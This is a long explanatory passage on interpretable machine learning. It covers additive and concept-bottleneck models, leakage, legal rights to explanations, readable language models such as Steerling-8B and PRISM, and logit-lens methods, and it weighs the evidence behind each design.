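The best-known example of an additive model exposing a mistake comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015). In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a separate system learned readable rules from the same data, and one of the rules it produced was that asthma lowered the risk of death.

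The pattern was real because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent patients with asthma home. The researchers could not tell what else the neural network had learned, so they chose not to use it on patients.

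Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model that included pairs of features on records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, and one of its graphs showed the asthma effect. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for similar reasons. Doctors could remove such a term or redraw its graph without retraining the model.

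Deleting the asthma column before training might not have worked, because the model could have picked up the same pattern from related columns, such as wheezing. The test patients with asthma had received intensive care too, so a corrected model that rates them as high-risk will be safer to use but score lower on the test data. The uncorrected model would come out ahead in an automatic comparison of accuracy, so someone with medical knowledge has to notice the problem.

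### Rudin's argument and the Rashomon set

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that trying to explain opaque models could perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should build readable models instead. Rudin and colleagues later added that when a separate explanation of an opaque model looks wrong, an expert can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Opaque models also tend to use more inputs, which gives people more chances to make typing errors. COMPAS, the commercial tool behind the Florida risk scores, can take more than 130 inputs, and typing errors may have added years to some people's time in prison. The tool seems to be no more accurate than a tiny decision tree that uses only a few facts about the defendant.

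They see no need for readable models in advertising, or in tasks where a person can easily check and correct the result, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan. They also don't promise that people will trust a readable model, since reading it may convince someone not to.

The argument depends on readable models being accurate enough. Rudin's main reason to expect this is the "Rashomon effect", a term that the statistician Leo Breiman took from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many datasets allow a large number of different models with almost the same accuracy. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small tolerance *ε* of the best:

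{ *f* in *F* : Loss(*f*) ≤ Loss(best model) + *ε* }

where *F* is the whole class of models under consideration. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that, under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. Imagine models as points in space, with similar models close together. If the set is large enough to contain a whole ball of complicated curves, and every such ball contains at least one simpler curve, then a simple model of nearly the same accuracy exists.

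*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why simple models so often do about as well as complicated ones on data about people. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on luck, such as whether they lose their job. This randomness makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another, and complicated models start to fit the randomness in the training data. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) calls this a large Rashomon ratio. When the ratio is large, even simpler models are likely to do about as well.

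Rudin's experience fits this account. Her team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes using repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. Boosting did no better than logistic regression, a simple linear model. The power company's engineers could read the linear model, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data.

The Rashomon effect also means that two models with the same error rate can refuse different loan applicants, so a bank that picks one of them is partly deciding who gets a loan. A refused applicant may receive a faithful explanation from a readable model even though another, equally accurate model would have approved them.

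### How much accuracy readable models lose

Two large comparisons give rather different impressions. Krishnamoorthy tested tuned models on 24 real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, including credit risk and health, and measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, uses chess-style Elo ratings. A model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to beat it on 91% of datasets.

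| Tuned model | Average AUC (Krishnamoorthy) | Elo rating (*TabArena*) |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | not tested | 1475 |
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 1450 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1409 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 1236 |
| RuleFit (about 130 rules and linear terms) | 0.9003 | not tested |
| Linear model | not tested | 882 |

The EBM matches XGBoost on AUC and nearly matches LightGBM, but its Elo rating implies that it would lose to CatBoost on about 80% of datasets. These results can both hold because Elo counts wins regardless of their size. *TabArena* also reports that the best method on each dataset had, on average, 15% less error than the EBM and 8% less than CatBoost. For a readable model with an AUC of 0.900, 15% less error would mean an AUC of 0.915. That difference might matter to a bank with millions of customers, but a hospital with 300 patient records probably couldn't detect it. On three small medical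 datasets in Krishnamoorthy's test, a compact model with short rules beat all the larger models by 0.5 to 1 percentage points of AUC.

Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. For tabular data, that now looks too strong as a claim about averages, though it may hold for a given dataset. Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems" also looks less secure now that a neural network leads the tabular benchmarks. But those benchmarks mix noisy and less noisy problems, so they don't test her claim directly.

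Another possible weakness of an EBM is that it usually models interactions between only two inputs at a time, which rules out some patterns. It can also miss a pair if neither input is informative alone, because training selects pairs only after fitting the single inputs. But in an artificial test with two such pairs among 100 inputs, the EBM had an AUC of 0.956, compared with 0.881 for XGBoost. In another artificial test, the answer depended on combinations of three inputs, and every model, including the opaque ones, did little better than guessing.

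The Rashomon argument is much weaker for images and text. Rudin points out that these problems have little randomness, since a photo of a chair always shows a chair. Complicated models can therefore keep improving without fitting noise, and there may be no large set of equally good alternatives. Readability also means something different for images and text. An additive model could have a curve for every pixel of an image, but nobody could learn anything from one pixel's curve.

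### Concept bottlenecks

One solution for images is to make the network identify concepts that people understand before it predicts an answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used a network *g* to turn the image *x* into scores for a fixed list of concepts, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space" in a knee x-ray. A much smaller model *f* then predicted the answer from those scores alone, so the prediction was *f*(*g*(*x*)).

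Training needs images for which people have recorded both the correct answer *y* and the correct value *c*ⱼ of every concept. This gives two kinds of error to reduce, one for the answer and one for the concepts:

Loss = *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λ* Σⱼ *L*_C(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)

*λ* sets how much weight the concepts get in the sum. Joint training minimises the sum all at once. Sequential training fits the concepts first and then trains *f* on the predicted scores. Independent training fits *f* to the concept values that people recorded, so *f* receives predicted scores only when the model is in use.

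Koh and colleagues tried all three on about 36,000 knee x-rays with ten concepts and on about 12,000 photos of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The x-ray model predicts arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3, and its error is measured as the root mean square error.

| Training | X-ray error | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
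| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. A sequential model trained on a quarter of the x-rays matched an ordinary network trained on all of them. Radiologists use these same ten concepts to grade arthritis, so the list leaves out little that matters. On the bird test, every version with concepts made more mistakes than the ordinary network. But in a version of that test where the backgrounds changed after training, the ordinary network got 63% wrong and the joint bottleneck got 48% wrong, probably because concepts such as wing colour depend less on the background.

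A user can also correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can change its score and let *f* recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologists took part, though, and real users would sometimes make the wrong correction.

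Corrections worked best with independent training, because *f* had learned from true concept values. In a joint model with *λ* at only 0.01, correcting the x-ray concepts slightly increased the error. The scores in that model no longer matched the meanings of their labels.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information beyond what their labels describe. Suppose a joint model gives "black wings" a score of 0.93 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both scores mean that the wings are black, but *f* can use the difference to tell the species apart. The explanation "black wings" is then incomplete, and a user who changes the score to 1 erases information that *f* was using. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), an early study of the problem using the same two tasks, notes that its results depend heavily on *λ*.

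The simplest remedy is to round every concept score to yes or no and train the two stages independently. This removes the decimals that could carry extra information, but it lowers accuracy. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on bird photos in which a bottleneck with rounded concepts identified 70.8% of birds correctly, compared with 75.2% for an ordinary bottleneck and 82.5% for a network without concepts. A version that represents each concept by a list of numbers reached 79.9%, but longer lists leave more room for hidden information.

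Hybrid models instead send the extra information to *f* through a side channel of unlabelled numbers. According to Gao and colleagues, training discourages that channel from duplicating the concepts. Users then at least know that the concepts are not the whole explanation. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user, a rule that leaky scores break. Nothing outside the concepts may change the output, which rules out hybrid models. The model must also combine concepts in ways that a person can follow.

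Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, replace the list of concepts with ordinary text. For most of their datasets, the method works like this:

1. A model that can process images and text writes five descriptions of each photo, following a checklist of features such as colour, shape and pattern.
2. A program deletes the names of species and other categories, so that the descriptions can't simply state the answer.
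3. A separate text classifier, which never receives the image, predicts the answer from each description, and the software averages the five results.

This caption bottleneck classified 76.9% of birds correctly, compared with 86.7% for the best bottleneck that works directly from images. It did better than all the others on food photos (93.7%), but reached only 84.2% on flowers, compared with 99.2% for the best image-based model.

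Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction, which is true in that no pixels reach the classifier. But the captioning model might recognise a species and describe its typical features instead of what the photo shows, and deleting species names would not prevent that. The text classifier is an opaque network, and the phrases that serve as explanations are found by post-hoc methods, using gradients and deleting words to see what changes. A reader can therefore see all the text the classifier received, but not exactly how the classifier used it.

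Users can also correct the captions. On the bird species that the model most often got wrong, adding one phrase typical of the correct species raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5%. This shows that the classifier responds to the text, but it is weaker evidence of how much a person's corrections would help, because the researchers chose each phrase knowing the right answer.

He and colleagues keep the list of concepts but have a language model choose the answer from the concepts' names. This method identified 81.5% of birds correctly, close to the accuracy of the network without concepts. A user can also mention a feature that isn't on the list, such as a crest of feathers on the head, and the model can take it into account.

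### Prototype models

Prototype models explain a decision by comparing the input with earlier cases. An image classifier of this kind divides an image into regions and compares the hidden state of each region with a set of stored prototypes, which come from training images. It multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results to get a logit for each answer. For a photo of a bird, the explanation might be that its head resembles the head of a particular sparrow in the training data.

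These comparisons are part of the computation, and nobody has to write a list of concepts. But the network may treat two heads as similar because of their colour, outline or lighting, and the picture doesn't show which. According to He and colleagues, finding out what a prototype represents takes further analysis after training, and users can't correct a prototype as they would a concept.

### Reasons that the law requires

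The official comments on the US credit rule suggest a way to choose the principal reasons for refusing a loan that works well with additive models and scoring systems. The creditor compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of applicants who just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose those who just passed average +0.9 for income, −0.2 for debt and +0.3 for credit history. The applicant with an 18% chance of approval falls short by 0.1, 1.3 and 0.1, so the main reason is debt. Creditors can also use other methods that give similar results, and the comments advise that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

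In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 27, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, clear enough to show which personal data affected the result and how. Sending a complex formula is not enough, so a bank could not meet this duty just by sending the applicant its additive model. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

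A bank with an additive model can read from its curves how different applicant data would change the result. A bank with an opaque model can find this out by changing the data and running the model again, so the ruling doesn't require anyone to use a readable model. A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

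Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR rule, the right can also apply when a human makes the final decision using the system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

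Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27 has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for the others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same high-risk category, so it is uncertain how much an applicant can demand under it before December 2027. Even then, a readable model can supply only part of the explanation. It can show that debt lowered the score, but if a loan officer made the final decision, the bank also has to explain what part the score played in it.

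## Building explanations into a language model

A loan model has a few inputs, so a person can check one curve for each. That approach does not work for a language model, which accepts whatever the user types and chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Developers instead make only one part of the network readable. That part may be the stored meanings of words, the weights, or the last hidden state, from which the model picks a token.

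### Word senses and aligned weights

In an ordinary transformer, the hidden state at the word "tablet" mixes the word's own meaning with information from the words around it. The Backpack language model keeps the two apart. As Gao, Meng and colleagues describe in their survey of built-in designs, each word has several sense vectors, which are lists of numbers that stay the same in every text. One sense of "tablet" might favour words like "dose" and another might favour words like "screen". The model adds up the sense vectors *v*ᵢ of the words so far:

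logits = *U* Σᵢ *α*ᵢ(*x*) *v*ᵢ

Here *U* turns the sum into one logit per token, and the weights *α*ᵢ are non-negative and depend on the text *x*. A developer can see how each sense affects the next word. But the weights come from a transformer that nobody can read, so it remains unclear why the model took "tablet" in its medical sense. According to Madsen and colleagues, Backpack models are also much smaller than the largest readable language models.

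B-cos language models change the arithmetic inside the network. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, so a large input can produce a large output even if it matches the weights poorly. A B-cos unit reduces the effect of poor matches:

output = ‖*x*‖ · |*c*|^*B* · sgn(*c*)

where ‖*x*‖ is the size of the input and *c* is the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weights (1 is a perfect match). With *B* = 1, two inputs of equal size with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 differ threefold in their effect. With *B* = 2, they differ ninefold. Training therefore pushes the weights to line up with the patterns that matter for the task.

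For any one text, the whole computation then amounts to a linear formula that gives each part of the input a contribution. Developers can convert and fine-tune an existing language model instead of training one from scratch. But changing a word in the text produces a different formula, so the contributions may not predict the effect of the change. The hidden states also have no labels. Gao, Meng and colleagues list less expressive power and less efficient training as the usual drawbacks of this family of designs.

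### Sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a whole network simple enough to follow. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had just a few connections.

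The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and looked for the part of the network that performed each task:

1. Software searches for the smallest set of units that can do the task to a fixed standard.
2. It freezes every other unit at its average value, so that those units carry no information about the text at hand.
3. The researchers count the connections left between the working units, which together form a circuit.

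The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuits severely damaged performance, so the model did depend on them.

One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 units and nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the other unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

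Another circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The full model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting this otherwise unexpected failure supports the explanation much more than its plausibility alone would.

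But the team chose three tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the surviving weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. Even so, explaining individual weights falls far short of explaining why a chatbot gave a particular medical answer.

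Sparse training also takes a lot of compute. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues could not easily go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely to ever match the best ordinary ones. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small mappings between the two models' hidden states, so that the sparse model could be studied in place of the ordinary one. The early results were promising, but this would be a post-hoc explanation, and as with other such explanations, the sparse model might not work the same way as the model it is meant to explain.

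### Prototypes from training text

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, adapt the prototype models used for images. Their design, PRISM, is an ordinary transformer until the last hidden state *h*. It then compares *h* with a bank of stored prototypes, keeps the few most similar ones, and splits *h* into two parts:

*h* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ + *r*

Each *p*ᵢ is a prototype, *a*ᵢ is its similarity to *h*, and the residual *r* is what the prototypes leave out. The output step is linear, so each prototype adds a separate amount to the logit of every token. During training, one term in the loss pulls each prototype towards the nearest hidden state from real text, and another pulls each hidden state towards the nearest prototype. A prototype therefore ends up at the centre of a group of similar training passages rather than being a copy of a single passage.

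Ley and colleagues give an example in which PRISM predicts the next word of a children's story after the phrase "can be fixed with a little", which describes a broken thing. PRISM gives high probabilities to "help", "glue", "love" and "patience", among others. A reader can see which prototypes raised each word's probability and which training passages lie near those prototypes. The residual and the transformer that produced *h* remain opaque. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, generated the prototypes' names, which Ley and colleagues treat only as rough summaries.

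The largest PRISM model has 1.6 billion parameters (weights and other trained values). Across the sizes tested, PRISM's average accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower than that of a matching ordinary model, and sometimes higher. Estimating which training examples influenced an output was about 500 times faster with PRISM than with post-hoc methods using the same amount of memory. Three of the four authors list Guide Labs as an affiliation, so PRISM is not independent of the company's other work.

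### Concept labels for a trillion words

People may find named concepts easier to use than prototypes. CB-LLM is a language model with a hybrid concept bottleneck, which includes a side channel. In adversarial training, one part of the system is trained to detect the named concepts in the side channel, and the model learns to remove the information that makes them detectable. The concept scores are then readable, but the side channel and the layers that produce the scores are not. CB-LLM's concepts also suit narrow tasks. For sorting news, they are categories such as sport and business, which would be of little use in a general chatbot.

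Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to use tens of thousands of concepts. Julius Adebayo, who led the tests of saliency maps on randomized networks, supervised the project. No suitable list of concepts existed, so the team made one with a system called Atlas:

1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code.
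2. Have Mistral Small, a language model from the French company Mistral, write short tags for each chunk. This produced about 14 million different tags.
3. Group the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, discard about 17,000 incoherent ones, and have Mistral Small name the rest.
4. Merge near-duplicates, which leaves over 33,000 concepts.
5. Train a smaller model to recognise the concepts, and use it to label all 11 billion chunks of Steerling's training text.

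Steerling learned its concepts from labels that were often only loosely right. Mistral Small also judged how well the smaller model's labels fitted new chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.94. A score of 3 means the concept is moderately present, and 2 means the connection is weak. Human raters who checked small samples from earlier steps gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the judge's.

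### The concept layer

Steerling's 32 transformer layers produce a last hidden state *h*, as in any similar model. The concept layer then splits *h* into three parts:

*h* = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ + *ε*

Each named concept has a vector *K*ᵢ and a score *k*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Another 101,196 concepts, which had no labels in training, have vectors *U*ⱼ. The residual is *ε*. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts for any token, which keeps the explanation from being thousands of lines long.

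Atlas labels a whole chunk, not each word in it. Training therefore requires only that a concept be active somewhere in the chunk, with probability

1 − Πₜ (1 − *k*ₜ)

where *k*ₜ is the concept's score at token *t*. Scores of 0.5 and 0.6 at two tokens, for example, give the chunk a score of 0.8.

Several other parts of the training are meant to keep the split meaningful. To reduce leakage, the software at first often replaces the model's own concept scores with the Atlas labels, then phases this out. One term in the loss pushes the unlabelled concepts to represent what the named ones miss, and another penalises overlap between the two groups. The software also switches off the residual at random to reduce the model's reliance on it.

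Guide Labs considered removing the residual, which would have made every prediction pass through concepts. In a smaller test model, removing it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, from about 36% to 31%.

Unlike most language models, Steerling learns to write by filling in a random share of the tokens, which are hidden behind a mask symbol during training. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks and replaces them step by step. Because the model is trained on text with missing words, hiding a word to see what changes meets Guide Labs' validity condition.

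### How a word's logit splits into concepts

Suppose Steerling is answering the person with diabetes and has written "This syrup can raise your blood". The next word is "sugar", with a logit of 3.2. An invented breakdown might look like this:

| Part of the hidden state | Contribution to the logit of "sugar" |
|---|---|
| Concept: diabetes care | +2.1 |
| Concept: non-prescription medicines | +0.9 |
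| Concept: cookery | −0.4 |
| Residual | +0.6 |
| Total | 3.2 |

Removing the diabetes concept at this layer leaves a logit of exactly 1.1. Unlike a SHAP value, the concept's contribution gives the effect of removing it without another run of the model.

The effect on the probability also depends on the other candidates. Suppose the only other candidate is "pressure", with a logit of 2.0, so that "sugar" has a 77% chance. If the diabetes concept has no effect on "pressure", removing the concept cuts the chance of "sugar" to 29%. If the concept also adds 1.8 to the logit of "pressure", removing it lowers both logits, and "sugar" still has a 71% chance. A list of contributions to one word can therefore make a concept look decisive when it hardly affected the choice.

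The arithmetic is exact even with a badly chosen or random list of concepts, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Removing a concept changes the output only if the software holds the residual fixed. Training makes the split informative by tying concepts to labels and keeping the residual small, and only tests can show how well this training worked.

The breakdown also covers only what happens after all 32 layers have determined how active "diabetes care" is. The contribution could be +2.1 whether the user typed the word "diabetes", the model inferred the condition from the name of a drug, or it reacted to something irrelevant in the wording. Telling these cases apart requires methods that examine earlier layers, such as the logit lens, which translates their hidden states into words.

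The 2.1 drop in the logit also doesn't prove that the label "diabetes care" is right. Removing the vector lowers the logit by the same amount even if leakage has put information about the patient's age into it.

### How much of a prediction has a name

Guide Labs measures how much of each prediction passes through concepts by comparing the sizes of the contributions:

share = (|named| + |unlabelled|) / (|named| + |unlabelled| + |residual|)

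In the "sugar" example, the concepts add up to 2.6 and the residual is 0.6, so the concepts' share is 81%. Steerling's average share was 87.6% before its developers trained it to follow instructions and 89.3% afterwards.

These figures include the unlabelled concepts. If "non-prescription medicines" were the only named concept in the example, the share would still be 81%, but the named part would be 28%. A high share therefore shows that the residual is small, but a person may still be unable to interpret most of the prediction.

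### Input words and similar training passages

Steerling can also score the input words using integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline. Training used either a mask or a real word, never a blend of the two. Madsen and colleagues argue that the mask baseline keeps the calculation within what the model learned from, but this is true only at the two ends of the path. Hiding the word completely and running the model again avoids the blends and directly measures the effect of hiding it.

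Steerling's other explanation is a list of similar chunks of training text. Another model has already turned each of the 11 billion chunks into a list of numbers. A small network converts Steerling's hidden states for a piece of its answer into the same format, and a search of the index returns the closest chunks. In a test with 1,000 chunks taken from the index itself, the search put the right chunk in the top ten 96.8% of the time.

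That test shows that the search works, but it doesn't show that the passages caused the answer. A passage about diabetes can resemble the answer even if the model would have written the same thing without it, and text that shaped the answer may look nothing like the answer. Madsen and colleagues say that they measure similarity, not cause. They also say that the similarity is guaranteed to reflect how the model itself represents the text when the same network handles both prediction and search. Steerling's index comes from a different network, so the method lacks that guarantee.

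In June 2026, Guide Labs opened Clarity, a chat platform that runs on Steerling, to invited users. They can click on a piece of an answer to see its concepts and similar training passages, though scores for input words were still to come. The launch post describes the passages as a way to "trace output to training data", which could easily lead users to think the passages are the answer's sources.

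### Do the concept names make sense?

Guide Labs tested the Atlas names on people in two stages. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed words that were unusually common in the chunks with that concept. Nine people saw only these lists and tried to name what the words had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and judged the list borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

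Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person in the study | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

Atlas is evidently good at naming a list of words, at least as good as people with the same limited evidence. But the study covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand of the library, and the word lists came from the labelled text, not from Steerling, so it can't show whether the vector Steerling learned for a concept matches its name.

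A separate measure comes closer to this. For a sample of concepts, Mistral Small rated how well the tokens that each vector raised most fitted the concept's name. The average was 3.77 out of 5 before instruction training and 3.81 afterwards, where 3 means a partial match with many unrelated tokens and 4 means a mostly good match. These scores are encouraging, though Mistral Small had also written the names.

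### Changing the output through concepts

If a concept's vector does what its name suggests, strengthening it, which Guide Labs calls steering, should bring the concept into the text. The software adds the vector to the hidden states from a chosen layer onwards, so the change passes through several opaque layers before it reaches the concept layer. The exact sum in the "sugar" example therefore can't be used to predict the effect of steering, which has to be tested separately.

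The team tried this on 72 random concepts. Mistral Small scored each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, original model | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, original model | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
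| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, about a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. Steerling had not been trained with added vectors, so Guide Labs included them in a further round of training on 150 billion tokens. Steering then worked better, but overall it still did no better than prompting the original model, mainly because the steered text read less well. The team did not report a score for prompting the retrained model.

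Suppressing a concept is difficult because a concept raises some logits and lowers others. When the team subtracted a concept about publishing, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely because the concept had been lowering their logits. The final method therefore removes only the concept's positive contributions and also pushes the hidden states away from the concept.

In an example from Clarity's launch post, Steerling describes a computer scientist as a man. Suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" makes the description gender-neutral, and Guide Labs suggests that this should give people more confidence in using the chatbot for hiring. One reworded description is very weak evidence for that, because the model might still rate women's applications lower. The example also raises doubt about the label, because readers wouldn't expect a concept called "Person-Role Nouns"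 to affect gender.

### What readability costs

Steerling's developers ran all the tests behind its performance figures. They compared its average scores with those of open models of about the same size from 2023 to 2025, using seven tests for the base models and six for the versions that follow instructions. Most of the other models' scores come from other groups' reports, so test conditions may differ.

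| Model | Base version (%) | Instruction version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling's base model as within about 10% of its rivals on average, which is roughly right. But the instruction version, which people chat with, scores about 26% below its rivals' average. The concept layer may not be the main reason, because the rivals used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. LLaDA, the closest match in design because it also learns by filling in masked text, scores ten points higher than Steerling's base model.

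To isolate the effect of the concept layer, the team trained small models with and without it. They fitted a curve to each group:

loss = *a* × *C*^*α*

where *C* is the amount of computation and a more negative *α* means faster improvement.

| Type of model | *α* without concepts | *α* with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Fills in masked text | −0.053 | −0.072 |

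Madsen and colleagues conclude that making a model readable reduces its performance by a small, fixed amount that does not grow with scale. However, they found a small, fixed shift in the exponents of the scaling curves, and curves with different exponents do not stay a fixed distance apart. Taken literally, the results imply that models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake the others, which the team does not believe either. A full concept library can make up 89% of a tiny model's parameters, but it makes up only 4% of Steerling's. The smallest models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the curve look steeper than it should. The results are consistent with a small performance loss at large scale, but they do not establish how small it is.

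The experiments' listed computing budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50 rather than the three orders of magnitude given in the paper's summary. The budgets for models with and without concepts overlap across only about a tenfold range. Steerling took about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these experiments, and the comparison includes no model of its size without the concept layer.

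Guide Labs used the small models to predict how Steerling would turn out. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the predicted 2.61. In the small models, the share of predictions passing through concepts and the match between vectors and names both improved with more computation. Extrapolating from computation alone, the team forecast a share of 91.5% and a match of 3.87 for Steerling, which reached 87.6% and 3.77. These forecasts are good for such a large extrapolation, but they don't test the claim that a much larger model would remain readable without performing much worse.

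The full training run also had problems that had not appeared in the small experiments. In a test at about a billion parameters, gradually hiding more of the text seemed as good as hiding a random share throughout, so the team chose the gradual schedule. At full scale, Steerling's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the middle of training and then fell by about a quarter as more of the text was hidden. The named and unlabelled concepts also began to overlap late in the run. The further round of training went back to hiding a random share and raised the MMLU score from 30% to 46%. It also reduced the overlap, but instruction training then raised it higher than before.

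## Reading what each layer of a network contributes

Steerling's breakdown of the word "sugar" starts only after 32 opaque layers have produced the last hidden state. To learn what happened in those layers, researchers can translate a middle hidden state into words, or divide the final score among the parts of the network that contributed to it. Both approaches work on ordinary finished models, so their explanations are post-hoc, and both can make a layer look more decisive than it was.

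### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Every language model has an output step that turns its last hidden state into word probabilities. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step early:

1. Take the hidden state *h*ₗ at layer *l*, at the last token written so far.
2. Normalise it in the same way as the model normalises its last hidden state, which brings the numbers to a standard size.
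3. Multiply the result by the model's output matrix *W* to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Apply the softmax and sort the tokens by probability.

As a formula, the reading is

*p*ₗ = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*ₗ))

The reading at the last layer is the model's real output, while the reading at an earlier layer is what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing.

The output matrix has only ever received last-layer states in training, and earlier layers may store the same information differently. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, this is why the logit lens gives uninterpretable readings in early layers. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

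*p*ₗ = softmax(*W* · norm(*A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ))

Researchers keep the model's weights fixed and train *A*ₗ and *b*ₗ until the reading matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. The resulting readings predict the output more reliably. However, *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) notes that a tuned lens can "skip ahead" past what the layer currently represents, because it is trained to predict the final answer.

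Anthropic's alternative, the Jacobian lens, calculates the correction instead of training it. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the hidden state would change the final layer's hidden state at the same and later tokens, and averages the results over 1,000 prompts. The reading shows which words the state tends to make the model produce, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, readings from the middle layers included words such as "halfway", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Readings from roughly the first third of the network were still mostly noise, and the basic method can only show concepts that correspond to a single token.

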